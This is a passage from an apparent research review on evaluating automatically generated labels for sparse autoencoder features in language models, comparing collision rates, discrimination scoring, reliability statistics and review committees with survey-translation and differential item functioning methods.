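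Leaving out those 307 features gives a rough idea of the inflation. Of the other 415 features, 286 (69 percent) still share a label, and the unresolved part falls to about 1.2 bits. Some of the remaining labels may also concern number, so the true inflation could be larger. But McCann counts labels as the same only if their wording is identical, which misses some repetition. For example, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels.

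Marks and colleagues used the labels to summarise circuits in diagrams that group features with the same role, so a repeated label is helpful there. A random sample of features would be a fairer test of whether labels can identify individual features.

McCann expects labels written by models to collide even more, but did not measure this. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SAEExplainer*, using 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared how similar the features' directions were with how similar their labels were, and calculated a collision rate, which is lower when labels better distinguish different features. The rate was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels (written by GPT-4o mini), 6.7 percent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7 percent for labels by an explainer that He and colleagues trained on activation feedback.

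These rates are not comparable with McCann's 82.1 percent, because they are based on similar meaning rather than identical wording. But a better explainer evidently removes much of the overlap. In one example, two features with very different directions had the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer described the first as HTML and CSS styling and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

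### When two features deserve the same label

Of the 106 labels that McCann found more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann counts all of these as collisions because an SAE feature belongs to only one layer. But a model carries much of its information from one layer to the next, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers are highly similar. If the model represents a plural noun in two successive layers, "plural nouns" is the right label in both. The label doesn't give the layer, but a database of features records that anyway.

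Adding the location to the label would not separate all the features. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 sites, each a combination of a layer and a component such as the attention output, so each site still has between five and six on average. All ten features labelled "she" are at a single site, as are all nine labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

Even features at the same site can deserve the same label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe redundancy, where distinct features in an SAE have nearly identical directions. They found more redundancy among the features that contribute most to the SAE's total activation. An accurate explainer should give duplicate features the same label, so the fault in that case is in the SAE.

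A single human concept can also correspond to several features that are not duplicates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, gives the example of a striped belly, which an SAE may represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Matching each human concept to a group of features consistently worked better than matching it to one. McCann accepts that some collisions reflect the model's own redundancy, but the 82.1 percent figure doesn't separate these from collisions caused by bad labels.

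This is a serious problem for the cheaper of McCann's two proposed corrections, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label:

$$S_{\text{adj}}=\frac{S_{\text{det}}}{n_a}$$

Suppose two duplicate features both respond to "she", and their shared label scores 0.95. The adjustment for sharing halves this to 0.475. A useless label that no other feature has scores 0.5 by chance and isn't reduced, so it ranks above the accurate one. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing "plural nouns" to "plural NPs" (noun phrases). It would make more sense to report the number of features that share a label next to its score.

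### Discrimination scoring

Detection cannot reveal a collision directly, because it compares the scorer's answers with only one feature's activity. McCann proves a simple version of this. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, any score that depends only on the label and that activity is the same for both.

Shared labels are more worrying when the features differ on texts the test doesn't include. For example, one feature might respond to "violin" in concert reviews and another in auction catalogues, and an explainer might label both "violins". Random test texts seldom mention violins, so both labels can get a perfect score, just as "the word stop" could for the "don't stop" feature. Detection would be more likely to reveal the problem with a more common concept. Plural nouns appear in most texts, so the label "plural nouns" should score poorly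 for a feature that responds to them only in algebra.

McCann's other correction, discrimination scoring, tests a label on texts that activate similar features:

1. Run a large set of texts through the model and record which ones activate each feature.
2. For the feature $f$, choose the $k$ most similar features. McCann uses Jaccard similarity, which is intersection over union for the texts that activate the two features. If $f$ is active on 100 texts and $g$ on 80, with 60 in common, the similarity is 60/120 = 0.5.
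3. For each similar feature $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The example has 40 texts of the first kind and 20 of the second.
4. Give a judge model the label of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
5. Count how often $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average over the similar features.

With $J$ for the judge's probability and $E(f)$ for the label, the score is

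$$S_{\text{disc}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\right]$$

A judge given the label "violins" has no reason to prefer a concert review to an auction catalogue, or the reverse. McCann puts the score for such a label at about 0.5, but the formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that returned identical probabilities would score 0. Giving half a point for each tie would fix this. The label "violins in concert reviews" should score close to 1.

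But Jaccard similarity would probably never pair these two features. If no text activates both, their similarity is 0, and the test would compare each with other features instead. McCann mentions choosing neighbours by feature direction or by embeddings, and conjectures that the choice would not change rankings much, but the violin example suggests it could matter a great deal. A sensible precaution would be to include every feature with the same label among the neighbours.

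The test can also help distinguish duplicate features from bad labels. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, step 3 produces no pairs, and even a better label could not distinguish them by their inputs.

With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, a label needs 64 judgments. McCann estimates that this costs about 32 times as much as a detection score, but EleutherAI's detection test used 70 texts per label, so the number of judgments is similar.

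McCann has not run discrimination scoring. EleutherAI ran a similar test in 2024, using the texts that most strongly activated a feature's ten nearest neighbours as the non-activating examples. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance, and it rose again with more distant neighbours. This suggests that the labels were too general to separate similar features. However, similar features are often active on the same texts, and EleutherAI did not remove the shared texts. Some of the supposedly non-activating examples may therefore have activated the feature, and a scorer who correctly said so would have been marked wrong. McCann's third step excludes such texts.

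### Labels that cover too much

An over-broad label may fit several features because it leaves out the condition that separates them. Neuronpedia labelled one feature in the small model Qwen3-4b "English negative contractions using 'n't'". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the feature and found that it responds to "can't" but stays inactive on sentences with "won't" and "don't". If the SAE also has features for "won't" and "don't", the original label would fit all three equally well.

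*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for such errors with closely similar sentences that do not activate the feature. This evaluation exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The paper also divides labels into structured components and uses an explainer that revises its labels through a branching search. It reports that both changes improve the labels. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later used counterexamples written by a model to test features that supposedly track reasoning.

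Discrimination scoring takes its counterexamples from texts that activate particular other features. Ma and colleagues' method does not need information about those features, so it can expose an overly broad label even when no other feature covers the extra texts.

It is unclear how common overly broad labels are. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into regular expressions (text search patterns). About half of the labels matched their features almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Regular expressions work best for labels about specific wording, so the result may not extend to features for more abstract ideas.

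Han and colleagues measure more clearly how much testing can improve labels. Their system, SAGE, uses GPT-5 to propose four explanations of a feature from the ten texts that activate it most strongly. It then writes a new text for each explanation, measures the feature's activation on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. They compared SAGE's explanations of 120 features from three models with Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5.

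| Average over the 120 features | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generation: new texts written from the label activate the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Prediction: the label predicts activations on unseen texts | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The gain in generation is large, but SAGE selects for it by keeping explanations whose texts activate the feature. A label that is too narrow can still score well, since the texts written from it may all fall within the part of the feature's range that the label describes. The smaller gain in prediction is probably a better guide to how much more faithful the labels are.

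### Features with several meanings

Existing pipelines usually write one label per feature, even when the feature responds to several unrelated things. SAGE can accept more than one explanation, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, which always writes five.

PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a feature's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 most strongly activating texts. PRISM gave one GPT-2 XL neuron labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among others, although OpenAI's project had marked that neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

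To score a label, the PRISM team had a model write texts that fit it and compared the feature's activations on these with its activations on control texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL neurons:

| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| Other features' PRISM labels, best of five | 0.65 |
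| Other features' PRISM labels, average of five | 0.52 |

The jump from 0.64 to 0.85 makes PRISM look better than it is, because taking the best of five labels raises the score even when all five belong to other features. A typical PRISM label scores about as well as one of OpenAI's. Still, 0.85 is well above the 0.65 for the best of five wrong labels, so most neurons probably have at least one label that fits. The test doesn't show whether the five labels together cover everything a neuron responds to.

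PRISM's extra labels brought no clear gain for SAE features. On GPT-2 small, its best label scored 0.57, the same as the single label from a rival method. On Gemma, PRISM scored 0.54 and the rival 0.58. SAEs are supposed to separate meanings already, which may leave less for extra labels to add. But scores this close to chance suggest neither method's labels worked well on this test.

### Repeated wording and translators' notes

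Translation can also give different questions the same wording. German uses "Sicherheit" for both safety and security, so two English questions, one about a neighbourhood's safety and one about its security, could end up identical in German. Back translation into English can likewise hide differences between German words, as "depressed" did in the item on feeling downhearted.

A survey translator works through the whole questionnaire and would probably notice the repeated question, but an explainer usually labels one feature at a time, without seeing the labels it has already written. It would take little compute to search the finished labels for repeats and send the features that share one back to the explainer together, with texts that activate one but not another.

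Translators can record a lost distinction in a note, and TRAPD, the team procedure for translating surveys, includes documentation as a separate step. The corpus that McCann studied also has a notes column, and some notes distinguish features that share a label. Some "plural nouns" features have notes about algebra, scientific and coding contexts, or several languages. One has a note that it applies mainly to objects in prepositional phrases, with the comment "not sure if spurious". Others have notes that they predict "are" or "were", which describes the model's output more than the nouns.

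Of the 70 features with a note, 39 (56 percent) have one that hedges the label with words such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". This share can't be generalized to all labels, because people tend to write a note when they have something to qualify. It is also unclear how many of the other 652 labels needed a note. Only about a tenth of the features have notes, so the notes could not have resolved most of the repetition, but a pipeline that keeps only the short label loses even the distinctions they do make.

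## Independent translation and review: how far labels and scores depend on the pipeline

Translators' notes are most useful while the wording can still change. In TRAPD, two translators work separately, explain their choices to a reviewer and record what they rejected. A team procedure of this kind removed all 29 known issues from Behr and Braun's German questions. Labelling pipelines usually take one label from one explainer and score it without review. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the label and its score would change with a different explainer, different texts or different wording.

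### How the European Social Survey translates a question

TRAPD stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. The European Social Survey's designers write the questions in British English, and national teams translate them into every language that at least 5 percent of their country's population speak as a first language, according to the survey's *Translation* page. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) explains who does what.

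At least two translators work from English into their mother tongue, and each normally translates the whole questionnaire. Countries that share a language with another participant may instead split the questions between translators, in alternating blocks of four or five. A second draft often exposes personal blind spots and regional habits that a lone translator could not notice. Mohler and colleagues add that two drafts dispel the idea that only one translation can be right.

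The reviewer, who has to know questionnaire design as well as both languages, then meets the translators and goes through the drafts question by question. Discussing them aloud helps because interviewers read many survey questions aloud, and a phrase can look fine on paper but sound stilted. If the group can't agree, an adjudicator decides, often the survey's national coordinator, who knows what the question is meant to measure. One person may be both reviewer and adjudicator.

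In the pretest, people from the target population try out the agreed version. Outside specialists also check a selection of items, and a question can go back to the adjudicator after either check. In *Documenting Survey Translation*, Behr and Zabal (2020) advise teams to keep the first drafts, interim versions and final text, with comments on difficulties and noteworthy decisions. In a repeated survey, a new team may need these records years later to find out why a question departs from the English.

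A small Australian project shows what each step can catch. *Translating best practice into real practice* (Vujcich, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of TRAPD to translate a sexual health questionnaire into Khmer, Karen, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese.

| Step | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Review | One Khmer draft had "unprotected" instead of "casual" sexual partner | Use the other draft |
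| Review | Both Vietnamese drafts had an unsuitable term for chlamydia | Use a third term from the reviewer |
| Adjudication | The Karen reviewer preferred a heading that covered only sex between men and women | Overrule the reviewer, since the survey covered all sexual relationships |
| Pretesting | The character for "not" was missing from a Karen item | Put it back |

In each language, the two translators produced identical versions of at most nine of the 51 questions. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a formal or an informal "you", but a reader with only one draft could not have known which differences mattered.

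The project's Khmer and Vietnamese reviewers each chose one draft as a whole and gave no reasons, so the adjudicator had no arguments to weigh and accepted their choice. The small pretest groups, of three to 20 people, were another weakness. Vujcich and colleagues say they cannot tell whether following the procedure more closely would have produced better translations.

### One invented feature through the same steps

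Suppose an SAE feature is active on phrases like "two cups of flour", and two different models label it without seeing each other's labels. Explainer A gets the texts with the strongest activations, which all come from recipes, and writes "cooking ingredients". Explainer B gets texts from the whole range of activation strengths and writes "measured quantities".

The reviewer can run any text through the model and read off the feature's activation, so the disagreement is easy to investigate:

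| Text | Activation | Fits "cooking ingredients"? | Fits "measured quantities"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| two cups of flour | 8 | yes | yes |
| sift the flour and add butter | 0 | yes | no |
| a litre of paint | 3 | no | yes |
| five miles of road | 0 | no | yes |

Both labels fail, much as both Vietnamese terms for chlamydia did. The reviewer drafts two more, "recipe measurements" and "amounts of a substance by weight or volume", and prefers the first because recipes activate the feature most strongly. The adjudicator knows that the team wants to find every text that activates the feature, including the one about the litre of paint, and so chooses the wider label.

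For the pretest, a scorer that took no part in the discussion applies this label to 40 new texts, some written as hard counterexamples. It wrongly accepts "the parcel weighs two kilos" and "add 200 g butter". The feature apparently activates only when the word "of" is present, so the team changes the label to "an amount followed by 'of' and a substance". Because they revised the label to fit these 40 texts, they have to test it on new ones.

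The record lists the four rejected labels, each with a text that ruled it out. A researcher who later wonders why the final label doesn't mention recipes can look up the text about a litre of paint that ruled them out.

Doing all this for 131,000 features would take a lot of compute, so it is worth knowing which steps change the result most.

### Five draws, two explainers and three paraphrases

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study, four researchers at ETH Zürich changed one part of the labelling pipeline at a time and measured how far the scores moved. They used SAE features from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied four things:

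- Corpus: the texts came from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- Draw: they took five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label from the same ten texts.
- Wording: they compared each label with three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash scored every label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the model rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept. The score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are also the clearest examples.

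Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' stable scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores when only the pipeline changes. The researchers treat an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

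Suppose three features each get a score from two draws. The table shows two versions, one where the features are far apart and one where they are close together.

| Feature | Far apart, draw 1 | Far apart, draw 2 | Close, draw 1 | Close, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Every feature's two scores differ by 0.1, so the variance within features is half the squared difference, or 0.005, in both versions. When the features are far apart, their averages are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.04. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance, so 0.0025 of the 0.04 is noise and the other 0.0375 is real differences between features. The ICC is 0.0375/(0.0375 + 0.005) = 0.88.

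When the features are close together, their averages are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62, and the same calculation gives only 0.0039. The ICC is 0.0039/(0.0039 + 0.005) = 0.44. The scores are as noisy as before, but their reliability has fallen from good to poor because the features are more alike. If the averages vary less than noise alone would cause, the estimate is negative.

These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

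| Varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Detection scores barely depended on a label's wording and depended only moderately on which model wrote the label. But drawing ten new texts from the same corpus removed most of the original differences in score between features. Fuzzing scores had a low ICC under every change tested.

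### Labels that agree and scores that don't

One Pythia feature responds to algebra. In three of the five draws, the explainer gave it the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the other two labels were very close. But the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Anyone who compared only the labels would have concluded that the pipeline was stable. Each new draw apparently changed both the texts the explainer read and the test texts, and the researchers attributed the spread in scores to the test texts.

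Labels can also change while scores stay fairly similar. One Apertus feature got a label about headings and titles when the texts came from the Pile, one about attributing statements when they came from Wikipedia, and one about assembly language when they came from GitHub. Its simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82.

The researchers conclude that a quick comparison of labels does not reveal unstable scores, though they had hoped it might. The measure they used, cosine similarity between text embeddings, seems to be part of the reason. The labels about headings, statements and assembly language had an average similarity of 0.836, compared with 0.964 for the near-identical algebra labels. A measure that rates such different labels as so similar will make most explainers appear to agree.

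Agreement between explainers is weak evidence that a label is right, and almost no evidence that its score would hold up in a new test. For someone with a limited budget, testing a label on several draws of texts is more useful than testing several rewordings of it. The researchers similarly recommend that a team repeat the scoring with new draws and report the ICC along with the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. Behr and Zabal ask survey teams for similar documentation, which they find published studies often omit.

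### Weak points in the evidence

The ICC for detection could be low because the features are too alike for any test to rank them reliably, as in the invented example. Each detection test seems to have used 20 texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between features in the draw experiments was also only about 0.05, so two features typically differed by one or two answers.

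However, the experiments with two explainers had an equally narrow spread and still produced ICCs of 0.747 and 0.846, so narrow spread can't be the whole explanation. The choice of texts does seem to matter more than the choice of explainer. The comparison with paraphrases is less fair because features in those experiments differed two to three times as much, which raises the ICC whether or not the wording matters. The paraphrases also came from the scorer, Gemini Flash. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, detection stayed high at 0.868, but purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

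Researchers using different explainers may pick out different features even when the ICC is good. For Pythia, the ten features with the best detection scores under one explainer shared only about one feature with the ten best under the other. Scores moved in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tied for a place in the top ten.

In the simulation results, the average score over all features should hardly change from one random draw to the next, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 for Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 for Apertus. Ordering the five draws by average score gave the same order for both models. Something in the set-up evidently shifted the scores of all the features together. The code may have picked texts from the same positions in each feature's ranking, a little like the repeated positions that Chen found on Neuronpedia. ICC counts a shared shift as instability within each feature,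 so the ICC values near zero probably make individual features look more erratic than they are. But the rankings of features were also unstable, since the top ten in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

Fuzzing may have done badly because this version of the test barely worked. Average scores were between about 0.51 and 0.57, well below what Paulo and colleagues found for a typical label. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, the scores contain few stable differences between features.

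Labels can also differ between corpora because the feature responds to different things in each. One Pythia feature had labels about bacteria and infections on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both could be right, and a reader would want to know about both. The researchers accept this, but they found poor reliability even between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar web text. The Pile also contains code and academic papers, so the two are less alike than that suggests.

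The study's main result is that pipeline choices account for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does, although this compares four sources added together with one. The type of SAE was not always negligible. On Apertus, one type averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two about 0.62. But with only one sample from one corpus, researchers comparing SAEs can't tell whether such a gap is due to chance in the sampling.

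### Whether several models make a committee

A second translator is useful because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose three explainers each miss an important condition on 30 percent of features. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it on only 2.7 percent of features (0.3³).

Now suppose all three read the same texts, and on 20 percent of features those texts contain no sign of the condition, so all three miss it. On the other 80 percent, each misses it one time in eight, which keeps each one's overall error rate at 30 percent. But all three are now wrong on about 20 percent of features (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), so three agreeing labels would be hardly more reassuring than one.

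The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. The texts that most strongly activated the "buffer" feature contained nothing about Buffy, so adding more explainers would probably have produced the same narrow label. Giving each explainer a different sample of texts might have helped, but using models from different companies would not have.

Models can also share tendencies that come from their training rather than from the texts, and this problem is especially severe when a committee is one model with several prompts. The US Census Bureau has some evidence on this from survey translation. In *Can Generative AI Enhance Spanish Questionnaire Translation Review*, Goerman, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) had bilingual researchers review Spanish translations from two surveys, first alone and then in consensus meetings. One round was open-ended and the other followed a formal checklist.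 GPT-5 mini also reviewed the translations, with prompts based on each method's training materials.

The checklist led the human reviewers to comment more on general survey methodology and on problems in the English original. The model's recommendations were largely the same with either prompt, so the second prompt added little, although it was meant to produce a different kind of review.

The model and the people seldom agreed:

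| Comparison of recommendations | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same recommendation | 1 |
| Partly the same | 15 |
| Different | 44 |
| Only the people or only the model made one | 69 |

The only match was a wrong translation of "LED lightbulbs". Such different lists might mean that the model is a valuable extra reviewer, or that many of its suggestions are useless. For example, it sometimes suggested translating instructions meant for the interviewer. Goerman and colleagues have not yet assessed the quality of its recommendations. Two human teams might also produce rather different lists, as readers of back translations did on Guam and in Behr's study.

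In an earlier experiment, *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, Metheney and Yehle (2024) used language models before the first step of TRAPD. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what would be hard to translate in 282 English survey questions, either in general or into Spanish for Spain or Mandarin for mainland China. Some questions contained deliberate problems, such as the vague word "peers" in "How many peers do you have at work?" The models' output included useful warnings about inconsistent concepts, sensitive subjects, levels of formality and ideas that don't exist in the other culture.

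Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably give better advice. But the prompt's request for up to five aspects that "will be difficult to translate" implies that every question has some. A model will tend to list some, so a researcher would need to know how many warnings it gives about easy questions. Metheney and Yehle see the model as a way to prepare notes for translators, and don't expect it to replace any of the existing steps.

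### DECODE and its three explainers

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for checking feature labels that is similar to a review meeting. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people often code the same interviews separately and then compare their codes. The tool shows a reviewer three labels for each feature, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with three scores for each label. The models did not all work from the same selection of texts, which gives them some independence.

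To measure agreement, the tool breaks the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase gets a weight $w$ of one divided by the number of phrases in its label. With three explainers, the consensus score is

$$S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{|E_k|-1}{2}\sum_{j\in C_k} w_j$$

where $C_k$ is a group of phrases and $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers that contributed to it. Suppose one label is "missing items", another is "absence, and omitted citations", and the last is "legal text". If only "missing items" and "absence" go together, their group has two explainers and a total weight of 1 + 0.5. This gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and dividing by 3 gives a consensus of 0.25.

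Kim and colleagues warn that explainers may agree because they share biases, which is why the tool also displays scores and the original texts. But Llama is both an explainer and the scorer, so the scores are not fully independent of the labels.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9b. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels fitted the remaining features, and finally decided what had gone wrong with the rest. In one pair, the first feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second was active only on "state". Both labels were accurate, but the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Nobody would notice that exception from the first feature's examples alone, so it helps to read features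 side by side.

The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One researcher read the explainers' consensus before the texts. The explainers had linked one feature to "missing", so the researcher searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the researcher found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers form their own view of the texts before they see the explainers' consensus. TRAPD gives its translators similar protection by having them finish their drafts before the meeting.

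Kim and colleagues then tested how well people and scores sorted features into five categories: well explained, arbitrarily split, noisy, and two for different kinds of incomplete label. They measured this with macro-F1, which averages the categories' F1 scores so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Who did the sorting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Score thresholds alone | 0.36 |
| One researcher | 0.37 to 0.41 |
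| Two researchers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three researchers | 0.62 |

Most of the committee's gain over individual researchers is due to the individuals' low scores on features they did not inspect themselves. Each researcher inspected only a small number of features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Individual researchers scored 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had inspected, about the same as all three together, but only 0.23 to 0.29 on those left to the classifier.

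The test set consisted of the 233 features that at least one of the three researchers had inspected, so combining their work replaced the classifier's guesses with human judgments. These replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct answers across the three sessions, while voting on features that several people had inspected added only nine. The researchers never discussed their disagreements, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a review meeting would add. The answers treated as correct are also uncertain, since they came from one of the paper's authors, who had read the reasoning of a language model that labelled the same features.

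The scores alone misclassified 58 percent of the features with no coherent pattern as "well explained". The human reviewers caught most of these, which is a good reason to keep people in the process even if three reviewers are not much better than one.

Kim and colleagues suggest a shared codebook of settled cases, which would partly serve the purpose of TRAPD's documentation. However, DECODE has no real pretest. One researcher wanted to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature became active, but the tool displays only a fixed set of examples. SAGE can run this kind of test because it writes new texts to test its own explanations, but it relies on a single explainer.

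## Serbian in two scripts: whether a label holds equally across languages

Reviewers who could type new sentences into DECODE would probably type them in English. They might never learn that a feature labeled "airport" responds to English sentences about airports but to only some of the Serbian ones. They couldn't tell this from the label, or from a good detection score if all the test texts were in English.

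Survey researchers face the same risk whenever different groups answer a questionnaire, and they can check for it in two closely related ways. Tests of measurement invariance usually cover a whole set of questions, while tests of differential item functioning (DIF) cover one question at a time.

### A question about crying

Suppose a questionnaire on depression asks how often people have cried this week, with answers from 0 (never) to 4 (constantly). The usual model treats the answer $x$ as a straight-line function of the person's depression:

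$$x=\tau_g+\lambda_g\,\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of depression, counted from the average, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer. The loading $\lambda_g$ is the amount by which the answer rises with each step of depression in group $g$. The intercept $\tau_g$ is the expected answer at average depression. With invented numbers, the expected answers might be:

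| Steps above average depression | Women | Men with a lower intercept | Men with a lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, starting with the loosest. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same thing in each group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that researchers cannot compare the groups' scores at all without it.

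Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. The last column doesn't meet this requirement, because each step of depression adds 0.25 to a man's answer and 0.5 to a woman's. When the loadings are equal, a one-unit increase in the thing measured has the same meaning in every group, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which uses data from the European Social Survey.

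Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. The men in the middle column have the same loading as the women but always score half a point lower at the same level of depression. In *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, a Dutch study, scalar invariance means that equally satisfied people have the same item scores regardless of group. The three levels roughly match Behr and colleagues' construct, measurement unit and scalar equivalence.

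*The latent structure of depressive symptoms* notes that a failure of scalar invariance indicates DIF. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* distinguishes DIF from a true difference between groups. If more women than men report crying only because more women are depressed, a question about crying is working properly. It has DIF if equally depressed women and men answer it differently. The DIF is uniform if the same group scores higher at every level, as in the middle column, and non-uniform if the gap changes with the level, as in the last column.

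Real answers look more like the last column. *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, a review of a depression questionnaire, reports that "I had crying spells" was the only item on which men's and women's response curves differed markedly. At low levels of depression, both sexes mostly chose the lowest answer. At higher levels, women chose higher answers, while even the most depressed men were most likely to choose "some or a little of the time".

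For yes-or-no questions, a common test is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. Researchers sort people into bands with similar total scores and, within each band $k$, count the reference group's yes and no answers ($A_k$ and $B_k$) and the other group's ($C_k$ and $D_k$). With $N_k$ people in the band, the combined odds ratio and its delta are

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k},\qquad \Delta=-2.35\ln\hat\alpha$$

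An odds ratio of 1 gives a delta of 0, which means no DIF. The American testing organisation ETS treats a delta smaller than 1 in size as negligible and one of at least 1.5 as large if it is statistically significant.

Han, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, a study of 6,525 older Koreans. For the question "Do you frequently feel like crying?", the delta had an absolute value of 2.27, meaning that the odds of a yes were about 2.6 times as high for women as for men with similar scores. The ten-question scale that included it still identified depression about equally well in both sexes, so one such question in ten need not make a scale much less accurate.

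### One sentence in four forms

For a feature label, texts take the place of respondents. The concept in the label takes the place of depression, and the feature's being active takes the place of a yes. A feature has DIF between English and Serbian if it is active less often on Serbian texts than on English texts that contain the labelled concept to the same degree. Write $Y=1$ when the feature is active, $c$ for how strongly the text expresses the concept and $g$ for the language. Without DIF,

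$$P(Y=1\mid c,g)=P(Y=1\mid c)$$

The condition on $c$ matters because Serbian web pages may mention airports less often than English ones, in which case the feature should be less active on the Serbian pages.

Translations are a convenient source of texts with matching content, but Serbian's two scripts provide an even closer match. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a computer can convert one into the other by a fixed rule. For example, the word for airport is "aerodrom" in Latin script and "аеродром" in Cyrillic. Conversion changes the tokens a language model receives but keeps the wording, grammar and meaning the same.

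Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, first tried this on 30 sets of sentences with Gemma models of five sizes. Karne compared the features active on two texts using Jaccard similarity (intersection over union). The similarity averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrasing a sentence in the same script gave about 0.54, so changing the script made slightly less difference than paraphrasing.

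The title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests the opposite, but the paper studies features and neurons chosen for their association with particular languages. Those features and neurons are probably the most sensitive to script.

The larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), examined the labels. Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about 100 each from news, instructional and travel texts, in English, Russian and Serbian. A program converted the Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin script.

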